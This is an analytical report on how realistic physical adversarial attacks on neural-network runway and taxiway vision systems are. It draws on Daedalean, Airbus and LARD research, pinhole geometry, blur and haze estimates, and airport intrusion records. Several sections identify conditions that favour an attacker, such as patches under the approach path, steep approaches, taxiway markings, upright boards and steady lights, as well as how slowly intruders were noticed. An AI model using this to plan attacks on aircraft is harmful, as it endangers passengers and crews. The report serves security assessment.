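# How realistic physical attacks on aircraft vision systems are

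## Aircraft vision systems and what a physical attack on them requires

Aircraft vision systems use cameras and software to work out where an aircraft is in relation to a runway or taxiway. Newer ones rely on neural networks, which are programs trained on large numbers of example images instead of being given rules written by a programmer. A well-documented weakness of these networks is that altering an image in the right way can make them give a wrong output. A physical attack does this by changing the scene in front of the camera, for example with a printed pattern, altered markings or light. Security researchers have made such attacks work on face-recognition systems and on networks that read road signs. They and some aviation engineers disagree about whether anyone could do the same to an aircraft that is landing or taxiing.

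### The two tasks

*How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, a page from Airbus's technology unit Acubed, describes how student pilots learn to land using a "sight picture". They use the apparent size and shape of the runway to judge how far away it is and whether the aircraft is on the approach path. Similarly, a landing network finds the runway in the camera image, and software calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's outline.

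Some airliners already land themselves without cameras. They usually follow an instrument landing system (ILS), in which antennas near the runway send out two radio beams, one for sideways guidance and one for vertical. According to Xataka's *Airbus está probando IA en una de las maniobras más delicadas*, such a landing needs a certified aircraft, suitable ground equipment, an authorised procedure and a trained crew. Airbus sees a use for cameras at remote airfields with little equipment, and in places where satellite navigation has become unreliable. Cameras are therefore attractive partly for security, because they can't be jammed by radio.

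The task is simpler on the ground. The camera records the painted centreline ahead, and a network estimates the aircraft's cross-track error (its sideways distance from the centreline) and heading error (the angle between its nose and the centreline). Steering then brings both towards zero.

In a simple landing approach, an aircraft descends at 3 degrees towards a runway on level ground. Its line of descent, the glide path, meets the runway at the aiming point, some way beyond the threshold, which is the near end of the landing surface. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of runway images by engineers from Airbus, Thales and French research institutes, measures vertical angles from a point 305 metres past the threshold. The aircraft's height is its horizontal distance from the aiming point multiplied by the tangent of 3 degrees, about 0.052. If the aiming point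 is 305 metres past the threshold, the aircraft is about 330 metres up six kilometres before the threshold and crosses it at about 16 metres.

The decision height is the height at which the pilot must either continue the landing or abandon it. With a decision height of 200 feet (61 metres), the aircraft reaches that point about 1,160 metres from the aiming point, or 860 metres short of the threshold.

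### From the camera to the controls

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete landing system that has flown. The Swiss company Daedalean built it and studied it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The system processes each image as follows.

1. A forward-facing camera takes a 12.3-megapixel picture, one of six each second.
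2. A first network searches the whole picture for runways, and conventional tracking software follows each one from picture to picture.
3. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software passes a crop of 128 by 128 pixels, centred on that runway, to a second network. This network puts out six numbers: the two coordinates of the point at which the runway's edges would meet if extended, three angles, and a distance in pixels that marks the threshold.
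4. Conventional geometry converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation, which also have six components. A single camera cannot distinguish a small runway nearby from a large one far off, so the software takes the true width from a database.
5. A filter combines successive estimates, smooths out noise and computes how far the aircraft is from the glide path, vertically and sideways, with an uncertainty for each figure.

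In the pilot-assistance version, the result appears on a cockpit display, with the runway's outline drawn over the camera picture, and the pilot flies. In the fully autonomous version, the same figures go to an autopilot. The FAA flights tried only the assistance version. Bougacha and colleagues use the same sequence in their research (find the runway, locate its key points, calculate the position), so the design is not unique to one company.

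For the centreline task, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical GE Aerospace system that would straighten the aircraft on the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and on each wing feed three separate networks, each of which estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The flight management system, the computer that normally handles navigation, calculates a correction from all three pairs of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

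The network in that study is tiny. Its makers trained it on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane, each first reduced to an 8-by-16 grid of grey values. A result from a network with 128 inputs is weak evidence about one that starts from millions of pixels, and vice versa. This matters because small networks like this one are convenient to study and so attract research.

### What had flown by October 2026, and what had approval

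Daedalean demonstrated its system to FAA staff on 31 March 2021 in a Cessna 182 over the Atlantic coast of Florida. A pilot from the avionics maker Avidyne flew the aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues report two flights and eighteen approaches, some to runways that had supplied training images and some to runways that had not. They evaluated each approach between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold (about 3.7 kilometres to 560 metres). The system also gave guidance all the way to touchdown, but they did not include that part in the assessment. Daedalean designed the system for daylight, and the second flight continued through sunset to test it beyond that limit.

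They judge that it performed well, but they also report failures. On two approaches, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system registered high uncertainty and gave no guidance. At dusk it missed a runway that the FAA pilots could see. Between airports, when no approach was under way, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. Resemblance alone, without any attempt to deceive the system, can therefore be enough to cause a false detection.

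TechHQ's *How machine learning technology is redefining flight safety* (2024) reports on a year of tests in which Leonardo flew Daedalean's camera equipment on two helicopters. The equipment, whose functions included landing guidance, was still an experimental demonstration system. The defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026. In its press release, Destinus (2026) calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but names no certificate, product or authority, so the claim is hard to assess.

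Airbus began its ATTOL project for automatic taxiing, take-off and landing by image recognition in 2018. DragonFly followed, with emergency landing functions and help for pilots while taxiing. Optimate came next. It is a mock A350 cockpit on a road vehicle that carries cameras, radar and laser sensors around a real airport. Airbus describes Optimate as an additional set of automated eyes for pilots during taxiing (MD80.it, *L’intelligent digital ecosystem di Airbus in mostra a VivaTech 2026*, 2026). At VivaTech 2026, Airbus presented its Vision Landing Application, which Xataka describes as still in the research phase.

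Acubed has also collected training data in flight. Paul Smith, its director of flight test, told a flight-safety audience that his team had fitted a twin-engined Baron with nose cameras and flown at least four approaches at each of 100 American airports in 81 flying days. He had a working prototype that identified the edge points of the runway and gave landing guidance, but he called true autonomous flight "way in the future".

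In August 2026, the Brazilian, American and European authorities certified a light jet that can land itself if the pilot is incapacitated, according to *Embraer Phenom 300EV certifié avec le système Garmin Emergency Autoland* (Dagouret, 2026). The announcement mentions no camera or neural network, so it is not evidence that a neural network that interprets runway images has passed certification.

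IO+'s *How Airbus is building Europe’s autonomous defense shield* (2026), a report on a talk by an Airbus research lead, describes certification as the biggest bottleneck, because authorities must move from checking software with predictable outcomes to accepting statistical arguments. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses Daedalean's landing system and a Boeing taxiing system as examples in its concept paper on machine learning, which it says is not yet definitive guidance.

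These public accounts describe only prototypes, demonstrators and research projects. None of them mentions an approval for a neural network that finds the runway or follows the centreline on a passenger aircraft. There could have been an approval that drew little notice, but anyone who claims in late 2026 that a painted pattern threatens airliners in service should first be able to name the system it would affect.

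### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. One form is the adversarial patch, a visible pattern computed to cause such an error and confined to one area of the scene. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), a survey since extended to cover work up to 2025, divides attacks by where the change takes place. A digital attack changes the pixels after the camera has taken the picture, while a physical attack changes the scene itself or interferes with the light entering the lens, so that the camera records a misleading image.

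A digital attack on an aircraft requires access to the image data inside it, and an intruder with that much access has already breached the aircraft's computer security and hardly needs an adversarial example. Digital experiments still show that a network is sensitive to small changes, but not whether anyone could produce those changes from outside. Wei and colleagues explain that this is hard because the alterations in digital attacks often cover the whole image and are too faint for a camera to capture.

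Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target network's structure and the numerical values set by training. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither and must either observe how the target responds to many inputs or compute the pattern on another network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Transfer matters in aviation because an avionics company has no reason to publish its network. Open substitutes exist, such as the one Bougacha and colleagues release for research, but only a test can establish how much less effective a pattern computed on a substitute is against a product.

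Wei and colleagues organise the literature around five applications: face recognition, self-driving, security surveillance, remote sensing and robots. Aircraft landing and taxiing are not among them. The closest task the survey covers is road-line detection, for which it lists attacks that resemble an attack on a taxiway centreline.

### Five conditions that must hold together

A physical attack on an aircraft succeeds only if all of the following are true on the same occasion.

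1. The pattern reaches a surface within the camera's field of view and stays there until the aircraft arrives. That surface might be the runway, the taxiway or ground nearby. In a chain like Daedalean's the choice is narrower than it looks, because the second network receives only the crop around the selected runway. An object well outside the crop could disturb the search for a runway, but not the measurement of the one already selected.

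2. The pattern appears large enough in the image. Distance shrinks everything, and on an approach foreshortening shrinks flat patterns further: a surface seen at a shallow angle loses most of its apparent length.

3. The pattern keeps its effect as the view changes. Wei and colleagues list distance, angle and illumination among the influences that distort a physical pattern between design and capture, and a moving aircraft adds blur. The usual answer is to calculate the pattern for a whole range of simulated views, which improves its endurance but cannot restore detail that the camera never records.

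4. The error occurs in time to matter. Daedalean's evaluated guidance ends about 560 metres before the threshold, where the pilot or another system takes over. On the 3-degree approach above, that is only some 300 metres after the decision height. An error that appears later has no effect through that system, and one that appears much earlier leaves time for correction. The filter also combines many pictures, so the pattern would normally have to work on a run of them.

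5. The aircraft moves. A wrong output from the network is only the start, because the geometry, the filter, other instruments, a comparison between cameras and a pilot may all stand between it and the controls.

The fifth condition is the easiest to overlook, and it can help either the attacker or the defender. Balduzzi and colleagues decided against having their network output the four corners of the runway, partly because a small error in any corner can produce a large error in the calculated altitude. However, their display draws the network's result over the camera picture. If the drawn edges match the real ones and the database is correct, the calculated position is also correct. A pilot who looks at the display in clear weather could therefore notice a displaced outline.

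The kind of failure an attack causes also matters. Paul and colleagues distinguish losing steering guidance from receiving incorrect guidance, and class both as catastrophic for their hypothetical system, which operates at speed on the runway. During an approach with a pilot at the controls, losing guidance is much less serious because the pilot can climb away and try again, whereas incorrect guidance that appears valid may take the aircraft off its path.

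An attack's chance of success is the chance of meeting the first condition, multiplied by the chance of meeting the second given the first, and so on through all five. If each chance were one half, the product would be about 3 per cent. The overall risk can therefore be low even when an attack gets an impressive result on one condition. No one has measured the real values, and they depend on one another. For example, a larger pattern is easier for the camera to resolve but also easier for airport staff to notice.

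### The dispute, and what could settle it

Many security researchers argue that because printed patterns and light have fooled neural networks elsewhere, they will fool those on aircraft too, and that designers should assume so. Some aviation engineers answer that limited airport access, distance, motion and the short duration of an approach make such an attack impractical. Both groups could be right about the part of the problem they know best, so it helps to ask which condition each piece of evidence applies to.

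Calculating how many pixels a pattern covers at the distance where the error has to occur can rule out some attacks, because a pattern that covers too few pixels will fail however it is designed. A pattern that is large enough may still have no effect. Airport records provide evidence about access, since they document how often people get onto airfields and how long unauthorised objects or markings remain there. However, they include only the cases that somebody noticed, and hardly any of the people involved were trying to deceive a camera.

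Researchers can run thousands of approaches in a simulator. They can also run closed-loop tests, in which the network's output steers the aircraft and so changes the next image. This makes simulation the least expensive way to test whether an attack would change the aircraft's path, but the simulated camera may render ink, haze and glare too cleanly. Trials with printed patches use real ink and real lenses, though usually at short range and on cars or drones, so their results need converting to the distances and angles of an aircraft's approach.

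Tests on a complete system give the best evidence of how realistic an attack is, because they include the filter, the other sensors and the pilot. They are expensive, and each applies to one version of one product. Even on its 2021 flights, Daedalean switched off the safeguard that rejects images unlike the training data, because the company had not finished building it. Engineers and regulators draw on knowledge of procedures and backup systems that outsiders lack, but readers cannot check their published judgements without measurements. A regulator may also ask a manufacturer to consider an attack without having found it feasible.

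Judging any of the experiments also requires knowing how the network performs without an attack. The centreline network that Paul and colleagues used was trained on pictures from every time of day, but its squared error at night was still four to six times its squared error in daylight, so an attack that adds less error than nightfall does has a modest effect.

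## What geometry and optics allow during an approach

The detail a camera can resolve in a pattern depends on distance, viewing angle, lens, exposure and speed. The effect of each during an approach can be estimated with simple arithmetic, without an experiment.

Unless a source is cited, the figures below are calculated from the following assumptions. An aircraft flies down a 3-degree glide path at 140 knots (72 metres per second) towards a level runway, whose aiming point is 305 metres past the threshold. The aircraft's camera points straight ahead and level, with a resolution of 4,096 by 3,000 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees. The resolution matches that of the camera Daedalean flew in Florida, and the field of view matches that of the LARD 2.0 images that Bougacha and colleagues released.

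### From metres to pixels

The standard tool is the pinhole model, in which light from every point of the scene travels in a straight line through one small hole to the sensor. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use it to compute the ideal image of flat objects of known shape, such as road signs and runway markings. They project the object's corners onto the sensor, then find which pixels fall inside the outline.

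The same model gives the size of any object in the example camera's image. Half the image is 2,048 pixels wide and spans 30 degrees, so the focal length in pixels is 2,048 divided by the tangent of 30 degrees, or about 3,550. The width in pixels of an object facing the camera is this focal length multiplied by the object's actual width and divided by its distance. An object 10 metres wide and one kilometre away is therefore about 35 pixels wide.

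A flat object on the ground doesn't face the camera. Its apparent length shrinks by the sine of the viewing angle:

height in pixels ≈ 3,550 × length × sin(angle) ÷ distance

From a 3-degree glide path, a flat patch at the aiming point appears about one-nineteenth of its true length, because the sine of 3 degrees is 0.052. A 10-metre square there covers about 35 by 2 pixels at one kilometre and 118 by 6 at 300 metres. It exceeds 10 pixels in height only within about 185 metres, which is the last 2.6 seconds. By then the aircraft has crossed the threshold and is about 10 metres up. The part of the approach on which Daedalean evaluated its guidance ended more than nine seconds earlier.

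Ten pixels is a rough guide rather than a measured limit. Each alternation of light and dark needs at least two pixels, so ten pixels can carry five alternations and two only one. Trials with printed patches are needed to measure how quickly real patterns lose their effect with distance and angle. But by this calculation, at one kilometre almost all the detail along the length of a 10-metre patch is lost before the network receives the image, and no method of computing the pattern can restore it.

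At such shallow angles, small changes in the viewing angle greatly change how long a flat patch looks. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) defines a landing cone for the first version of the runway dataset that allows paths between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. A flat patch looks 26 times shorter than it is at the lower limit and 15 times shorter at the upper one. Daedalean's prototype was designed for approaches of up to 8 degrees, and Balduzzi and colleagues report one flown at that angle. At 8 degrees the patch looks only seven times shorter, and the 10-metre square exceeds ten pixels from nearly 500 metres away. Steep approaches by light aircraft are therefore easier targets than airliner approaches in this respect. A runway that rises by 1 per cent away from the aircraft also makes a flat patch look about a fifth longer.

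Objects also block the view more easily at shallow angles. Balduzzi and colleagues show a camera image in which trees hide the corners of a runway, and give this as one reason for not relying on corners. At a viewing angle of 3 degrees, a 10-metre tree hides the 190 metres of ground behind it, and 30-centimetre grass hides nearly 6 metres.

### How published cameras compare

The example camera is sharper than the published ones that allow a comparison. Daedalean's camera had the same number of pixels but a wider lens. Vital Vision Technology's *VS-0828HV* gives that lens's focal length as 8 millimetres. 1stVision's data sheet *V0828-MPY2* lists a view 83 degrees wide and 66 degrees high for a different 8-millimetre lens made for the same sensor size. If Daedalean's lens was similar, its focal length was about 2,300 pixels, and objects in its images were about two-thirds of the size calculated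 above.

The LARD 2.0 images have the same 60-degree view as the example but measure only 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so objects appear at a quarter of their size in the example. Bougacha and colleagues chose that resolution so that a runway would still be recognisable at 6,000 metres. By the same arithmetic, a runway 45 metres wide is about 7 pixels across at that distance.

| Flat 10 m square at the aiming point, in pixels (width × height) | Example camera | Daedalean's flown camera (estimate) | LARD 2.0 images |
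|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 nautical miles | 6 × 0.3 | 4 × 0.2 | 2 × 0.1 |
| From the 200-foot decision height | 31 × 1.6 | 20 × 1.0 | 8 × 0.4 |
| From 1,000 m | 35 × 1.9 | 23 × 1.2 | 9 × 0.5 |
| From 300 m | 118 × 6 | 77 × 4 | 30 × 1.6 |
| Distance at which it is 10 pixels high | 185 m | 120 m | 46 m |

LARD 2.0 covers the approach only up to 280 metres before the threshold. Throughout that range, a flat 10-metre square at the aiming point is less than one pixel high in images taken on a 3-degree path. To be physically correct, an experiment that pastes a detailed patch of that size onto the runway in these images would have to shrink it to less than one row of pixels.

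The earlier LARD dataset has larger images. Its synthetic images measure 2,448 by 2,648 pixels, and most of its frames from real landings are 3,840 by 2,160 or 1,920 by 1,080. A conversion also requires the field of view, but Ducoffe and colleagues took the real frames from online videos that didn't describe the camera.

A manufacturer could also fit a narrower lens to see runways from farther away, but the camera would then pick up a pattern on the runway from farther away too. With a 30-degree view and the same sensor, every object would be a little over twice as large in pixels, and the 10-metre square would pass the yardstick at 400 metres. All these counts are for a perfect lens, however. Balduzzi and colleagues add colour fringes, darkened corners and sensor noise to some of their synthetic training pictures to make them resemble a real camera's output, and each of these effects removes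 some detail.

### Markings, upright objects and lights

Runway markings are also foreshortened, so their designers make them very long. The FAA sets the standard for them in *Standards for Airport Markings* (2019). According to the pilot-training site Boldmethod, each aiming-point marking is 150 feet long and 20 feet wide (46 by 6 metres), though it may be only 100 feet long on runways shorter than 4,200 feet. Boldmethod says the threshold stripes are also 150 feet long but only 5.75 feet (1.75 metres) wide. The number of threshold stripes can indicate the runway's width. *AIM 2−3−3 Runway Markings* (2017), a section of the FAA's manual for pilots, lists 4 stripes for 60 feet, 8 for 100 feet, 12 for 150 feet and 16 for 200 feet. For centreline stripes, the older American military manual *TM 5-823-4* sets minimum widths from 12 inches on visual runways to 36 inches on precision instrument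 runways, with 80-foot gaps between stripes.

From the decision height, the example camera records an aiming-point marking as about 19 by 7 pixels and a threshold stripe as about 7 by 13. A 36-inch centreline stripe is just under 3 pixels wide, and a 12-inch one just under 1. The standard markings are therefore visible when the landing decision is made, but only as plain shapes. A pattern covering an entire aiming-point marking would span about 130 pixels.

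The limit therefore applies mainly to patches with fine texture. An attacker can stretch a flat pattern lengthwise to compensate for the angle, as road painters do with words on a carriageway, but it would have to be 63 metres long to appear 10 pixels high from the decision height. False or altered markings don't need such detail. A long painted line, a covered threshold or a strip of ground with a runway's proportions is still recognisable when it occupies only a few pixels. The river with two bridges that Daedalean's prototype briefly tracked as a runway had this kind of coarse resemblance to one. Even a line narrower than a pixel can register because it brightens the pixels it crosses, though the effect weakens with distance.

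Upright objects facing the approach are not foreshortened. A board 3 metres square covers about 9 by 9 pixels from the decision height, while a pattern flat on the ground would have to be 57 metres long to appear as tall. However, an upright object near a runway is an obstacle, and everybody else can see it too.

A light's effect on the camera depends on its brightness against the surroundings rather than its size in pixels, so the same lamp has more effect at night than by day. A lamp far smaller than a pixel can still make that pixel, and often its neighbours, as bright as the sensor can record. Timing also matters if the light flashes. Daedalean's camera takes six pictures a second and exposes each for at most 5 milliseconds, so its sensor collects light for no more than 3 per cent of the time. Very short flashes that aren't synchronised with the camera would miss most pictures, while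 a steady light would appear in all of them.

### A patch under the approach

The aiming point is in one way the worst place for a flat patch, because an aircraft on the glide path always sees it at 3 degrees. The aircraft sees ground short of that point at a steeper angle. If the same 10-metre square lies 1,000 metres short of the aiming point, about 700 metres before the threshold, an aircraft 300 metres from the patch is 68 metres up and sees it at about 13 degrees. The patch then covers about 115 by 26 pixels, which makes it over four times as tall in the image as it would be at the aiming point from the same distance.

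With the camera level, the patch drops off the bottom of the picture 2.2 seconds later, when the aircraft is about 140 metres short of it. Just before that, it covers roughly 230 by 90 pixels. It is more than 10 pixels high for a little over five seconds in total, about twice as long as the patch at the aiming point, and nearly all of that time falls just before the 200-foot decision height. That timing is much better for an attacker than the last moments over the runway, but the attacker would need access to the land under the approach.

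The steeper view makes the pattern harder to design, though, because its apparent shape changes during the approach. Seen from the glide path, a patch at the aiming point grows but keeps the same proportions. The viewing angle of the patch under the approach rises from about 9 degrees to 23 during those five seconds, so its apparent length increases from about a seventh of the true length to two-fifths. A pattern stretched to look right at the start would look far too long at the end. To work throughout, a pattern would have to tolerate this change in shape as well as the growth in size.

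### Seconds and frames

The table converts each distance to time and to the number of frames (individual pictures) the camera takes in that time, at Daedalean's rate of six a second. It does this for the example aircraft and for a light aircraft at 65 knots (33 metres per second). The distances are to the aiming point, except in the second row.

| Part of the approach | 140 knots | 65 knots |
|---|---|---|
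| From 3 nautical miles | 77 s, 463 frames | 166 s, 997 frames |
| From 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the threshold | 44 s, 262 frames | 94 s, 565 frames |
| From the 200-foot decision height | 16 s, 97 frames | 35 s, 209 frames |
| Last 185 m | 2.6 s, 15 frames | 5.5 s, 33 frames |

The light-aircraft figures agree with practice. Balduzzi and colleagues put the length of each recorded approach in Florida at about 90 seconds.

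Even the last 16 seconds of an approach give the network nearly a hundred frames, so the number of frames alone doesn't show that an attack would fail for lack of time. The better argument is that there is hardly any overlap between the time when a flat patch looks large and the time when an error matters. A patch at the aiming point is less than 2 pixels high at the decision height, and its 15 good frames come after the decision.

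The filter averages out random errors across frames, but not errors from a patch that pushes every estimate in the same direction. To have this effect, the patch must keep pushing the estimates that way as its size in the image changes. From the decision height to the 185-metre point, a patch at the aiming point grows more than sixfold in both width and height.

Some parts of a system also skip frames. The computer on Daedalean's test aircraft was so slow that the network searching for runways ran only once every 1.4 seconds, so it would have run once or twice in the last 2.6 seconds. Between searches, the system could only extrapolate the runway's position from the rotation of the image, and it lost the runway for a few seconds during deliberately abrupt turns. Balduzzi and colleagues expected faster hardware to make such losses very unlikely in a production version.

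### Blur, dusk and haze

The aircraft's movement during the exposure blurs the image. The direction to a point changes at a rate of v sin(θ)/d, where v is the aircraft's speed, θ is the angle between the point and the direction of travel, and d is the distance to the point. Multiplying this rate by the exposure time and the focal length gives the blur in pixels.

Forward speed alone hardly blurs the aiming point, because the sine is zero for an object straight ahead. With an exposure of 5 milliseconds, the limit on Daedalean's camera, forward motion smears a point one kilometre away and 100 metres to the side of the flight path by about 0.1 pixel. The patch under the approach, seen from 300 metres, smears by about 0.7 pixel, which is negligible compared with its height of 26 pixels. Rotation matters more because it shifts the entire picture, whatever the distance. If the nose swings sideways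 or up and down at 3 degrees per second, every point near the centre smears by about 1 pixel. When the swing is up and down, that is half the height of a 10-metre square at the aiming point, seen from one kilometre.

Taxiing produces more blur than an approach but is much easier for an attacker to exploit. If a camera 3 metres above the ground moves at 10 metres per second towards a marking 10 metres ahead, the smear is about 5 pixels. The camera views the marking at 17 degrees, and a marking 1 metre square covers about 340 by 98 pixels, so the blur would remove fine grain but leave the shape intact. Motion therefore gives little protection on a taxiway, although some engineers cite it as a defence for aircraft in general. Even on an approach, the aircraft's forward speed is a minor obstacle compared with the shallow viewing angle.

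These figures increase in direct proportion to exposure time. At 20 milliseconds, which a designer might allow at dusk to collect more light, the picture smears by nearly 4 pixels for the rotating aircraft and by 20 for the taxiing one. Daedalean's camera kept its 5-millisecond limit and a fixed aperture, so its evening pictures came out darker than the scene looked to the people on board, which reduced the system's range. On the first of seven approaches to one runway around sunset, the system engaged 1.4 nautical miles away. That distance shrank as the light faded but stayed above 1 nautical mile.

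Fading light shortens both the guidance and the time available for an attack. If the system engages at 1 nautical mile instead of 2, the evaluated part of the approach, which ends at 0.3 nautical miles, is less than half as long. However, poor light probably weakens a detailed attack pattern before it impairs the landing system, which can work from the broad outline of a runway. On the same flight, the sun shone almost directly into the camera during the first few approaches. Despite severe glare, the system performed well on all three approaches to a runway that was not in its training data.

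Haze reduces contrast. Daedalean's system is meant for visibility of at least 4 kilometres. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which an object keeps 5 per cent of its contrast against the background. If haze removes the same proportion of the remaining contrast over every metre, then with 4-kilometre visibility a pattern keeps about 80 per cent of its contrast at 300 metres, 47 per cent at one kilometre and only 6 per cent at 2 nautical miles. Black paint on white may still be detectable at one kilometre, but subtle differences between printed colours start with less contrast and may be lost in sensor noise. Much worse weather doesn't help to settle the dispute, because the system isn't meant to give guidance in it.

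### What remains after resizing

The calculations so far cover the image at the sensor, but a network often receives a smaller version of it. In Daedalean's software, the first network draws a tight box around the runway. The software then enlarges the box to three times its size and resizes the image inside it to 128 by 128 pixels for the second network.

If "three times" refers to each side, the runway always fills the middle third of this crop, or about 43 pixels in each direction. Anything on the runway therefore hardly grows in the second network's input as the aircraft gets closer. On a runway of 1,829 by 46 metres, the size of the one at Melbourne, Florida, where the test flights took off, a flat 10-metre square at the aiming point is 6 to 9 pixels wide and 0.3 to 0.4 pixels high throughout the evaluated range. A sharper camera or a narrower lens makes no difference, because the resizing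 discards the extra detail.

The same patch takes up a larger share of a smaller runway. One of the test runways, at Sebastian, measures only 975 by 23 metres. With the same aiming distance, the patch there would appear about 14 pixels wide and half a pixel high from one kilometre before the threshold, which is still less than one row. To fill ten rows of the crop on the Melbourne runway, a flat pattern would have to be at least 240 metres long, which is closer to altering the runway than to adding a patch.

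This limit is tighter than those set by distance or blur, and the 185-metre figure for the full picture doesn't account for it. It applies to any design that crops the image around the runway and shrinks the crop to a small fixed size. The amount of detail left depends on each product's crop size.

The crop also excludes most patches under the approach. In the Melbourne example, a patch 1,000 metres short of the aiming point falls outside the crop once the aircraft is within about 1.5 kilometres of the patch, when the patch is only 2 pixels high in the full picture. By the time the patch is 26 pixels high, it can disrupt only the first network, which searches for runways. With a search every 1.4 seconds, that network would process about four images in which the patch is more than 10 pixels high. A single false detection would not be enough to offer the pilot a false runway, because the tracking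 software requires a minimum number of detections and sufficient confidence before it displays a runway for selection.

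## Records of intruders, paint and light at airports

The geometry limits an attacker to a very large alteration to the runway, a pattern on the ground before it, an upright object, or a light. The runway and taxiways are behind a fence, but the land under the approach is often outside it and may not belong to the airport. A light needs only a line of sight to the aircraft. Airports and governments keep records on all three kinds of access, mostly because of stowaways, protesters and dazzled pilots. These records give some idea of how often people gain access and how soon anyone notices.

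### Counting people on the airfield

Published American counts of intrusions differ by a factor of several hundred because they count different things. The largest comes from *Aviation Security* (2016), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit that covers about 440 commercial airports whose security the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates. GAO charted yearly events at perimeters and access points without giving exact figures. The Associated Press (AP), in a report carried by the Peninsula Daily News, read the chart as roughly 2,200 to 2,800 a year. CNN (2016) described the same data as an average of 2,500 "security breaches" a year.

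GAO calls the events "potentially related" to perimeter and access security because the TSA's reporting categories are not specific to perimeters, and it warns that the total may be too high or too low. The TSA's records include events as different as drunk drivers crashing into fences and baggage handlers smuggling drugs, so the figure of 2,500 breaches a year is not a count of strangers who reached runways.

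AP also made its own count from documents, some of which it obtained after a two-year legal fight with the TSA. Fox News' *US airport fence breach occurs about every two weeks* reports that AP found 345 perimeter breaches between the start of 2004 and mid-February 2016 at 31 airports that handle three-quarters of American passenger travel. From 2012 on, that is a little over one per airport per year. The true number is higher, because several airports refused to provide complete information. AP's earlier count, which ran to January 2015, found 268 breaches. Only about 39 of the 77 added since then happened in the following year, so the rest must have been older cases missing from the first count.

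In at least 44 of the 268 breaches, intruders reached runways, taxiways or gate areas, according to Security Magazine's *More Than 200 Airport Security Breaches In Last 10 Years* (2015). That is about four a year, which fits an independent estimate. William Rankin, who researches airport safety at the Florida Institute of Technology, estimates between zero and five pedestrian incursions a year, as quoted in Sottile's *A death on Denver airport's runway*. Sottile also cites a much larger FAA count of "vehicle/pedestrian deviations", which includes airport workers who enter a runway or taxiway without clearance.

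European figures are less complete. Parallel Parliament's *Military Bases* (2025) reproduces a British minister's answer to a parliamentary question, which gives the number of break-ins detected at Royal Air Force (RAF) bases. The figure includes only cases with some evidence of forced entry. A bill put to the Bundestag mentions repeated climate protests at German civil airports since the summer of 2023 but gives no number.

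| What the count includes | Number | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Events potentially related to perimeters and access points (GAO, as read by AP) | about 2,200–2,800 a year | about 440 US airports, October 2008 to September 2015 |
| Perimeter breaches (AP) | about 39 a year | 31 large US airports, 2012–2015 |
| Breaches that reached runways, taxiways or gate areas (AP) | at least 44 in 11 years | the same 31 airports, 2004 to January 2015 |
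| Vehicle and pedestrian deviations (FAA data in Sottile) | 70 in three months | US airports, first quarter of 2026 |
| Pedestrian incursions (Rankin's estimate) | 0–5 a year | US airports |
| Detected break-ins at RAF bases | 3, 5, 6 and 8 | UK, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 to November |

None of the people in these counts is known to have been trying to fool a neural network. Police reports describe many of AP's intruders as disoriented, intoxicated or delusional, and airport officials say that no case involved a known terrorist plot. The counts also leave out people who went unnoticed or gave up. They therefore show that fences don't keep everyone out, but they can't be used to estimate a prepared attacker's chance of success. Such an attacker might be better at getting in than these intruders, but would also have to bring enough material to cover tens of metres of runway and lay it out accurately.

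### How soon anyone noticed

In May 2026 a man entered Denver International Airport late at night and walked onto a runway, where a Frontier Airlines jet struck and killed him during take-off. Twelve people on the aircraft suffered minor injuries. Brown (2026), reporting for AP, says the man took about two minutes to get from the fence to the runway. An alarm had gone off, but the worker who checked the cameras missed him.

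Accounts of what happened next differ. In the Los Angeles Times' *Denver airport security initially missed trespasser who was killed by plane* (2026), the airport's chief executive says federal officials told the airport about the trespasser minutes later. Brown reports that airport officials didn't know he was on the runway until the pilot told the control tower that the aircraft had hit somebody.

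Another person reached the Denver airfield on an afternoon in October 2026. Police detained them, but in the first report, *Person trespasses onto DIA airfield, detained by Denver police*, Denver7 could not establish how long that had taken. Jeff Price, a former security manager at the airport, told the station that a perimeter fence exists to delay people while staff respond. The fence did not delay the intruder in May long enough for staff to do so.

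The German protests of 2024 provide a second set of times. Members of Last Generation, a climate group, glued themselves to the ground at several airports:

- In Munich in May, the protest led to 60 cancelled flights, according to Flying's *German Climate Activists Glue Themselves to Tarmac, Halting Flights*.
- At Cologne-Bonn on 24 July, activists entered at about 5 a.m., according to Esser and Wagner (2024), in *„Letzte Generation“ dringt wieder auf einen NRW-Flughafen*, a question by two opposition members of the state parliament. Burger and Lauer, of Reuters, report that the airport halted all flights shortly before 6 a.m. local time.
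- In Frankfurt the next day, a protest caused more than 100 cancellations, as DW's *Frankfurt airport* (2024) reports.
- On 15 August, eight activists protested at four airports from about 5 a.m. Nuremberg stopped flights for about an hour, according to ABC News' *Climate activists protest at several German airports*.

At Cologne-Bonn, up to an hour may have passed between the activists' entry and the halt in flights. Both times are approximate, and staff may have seen the activists well before stopping traffic. The protesters also wanted attention and published their own pictures, so these cases are poor evidence of how long a quiet intruder would go unnoticed. They are better evidence that an airport stops flights once it knows about an intruder, which would leave an attacker with no aircraft to deceive on the closed runway.

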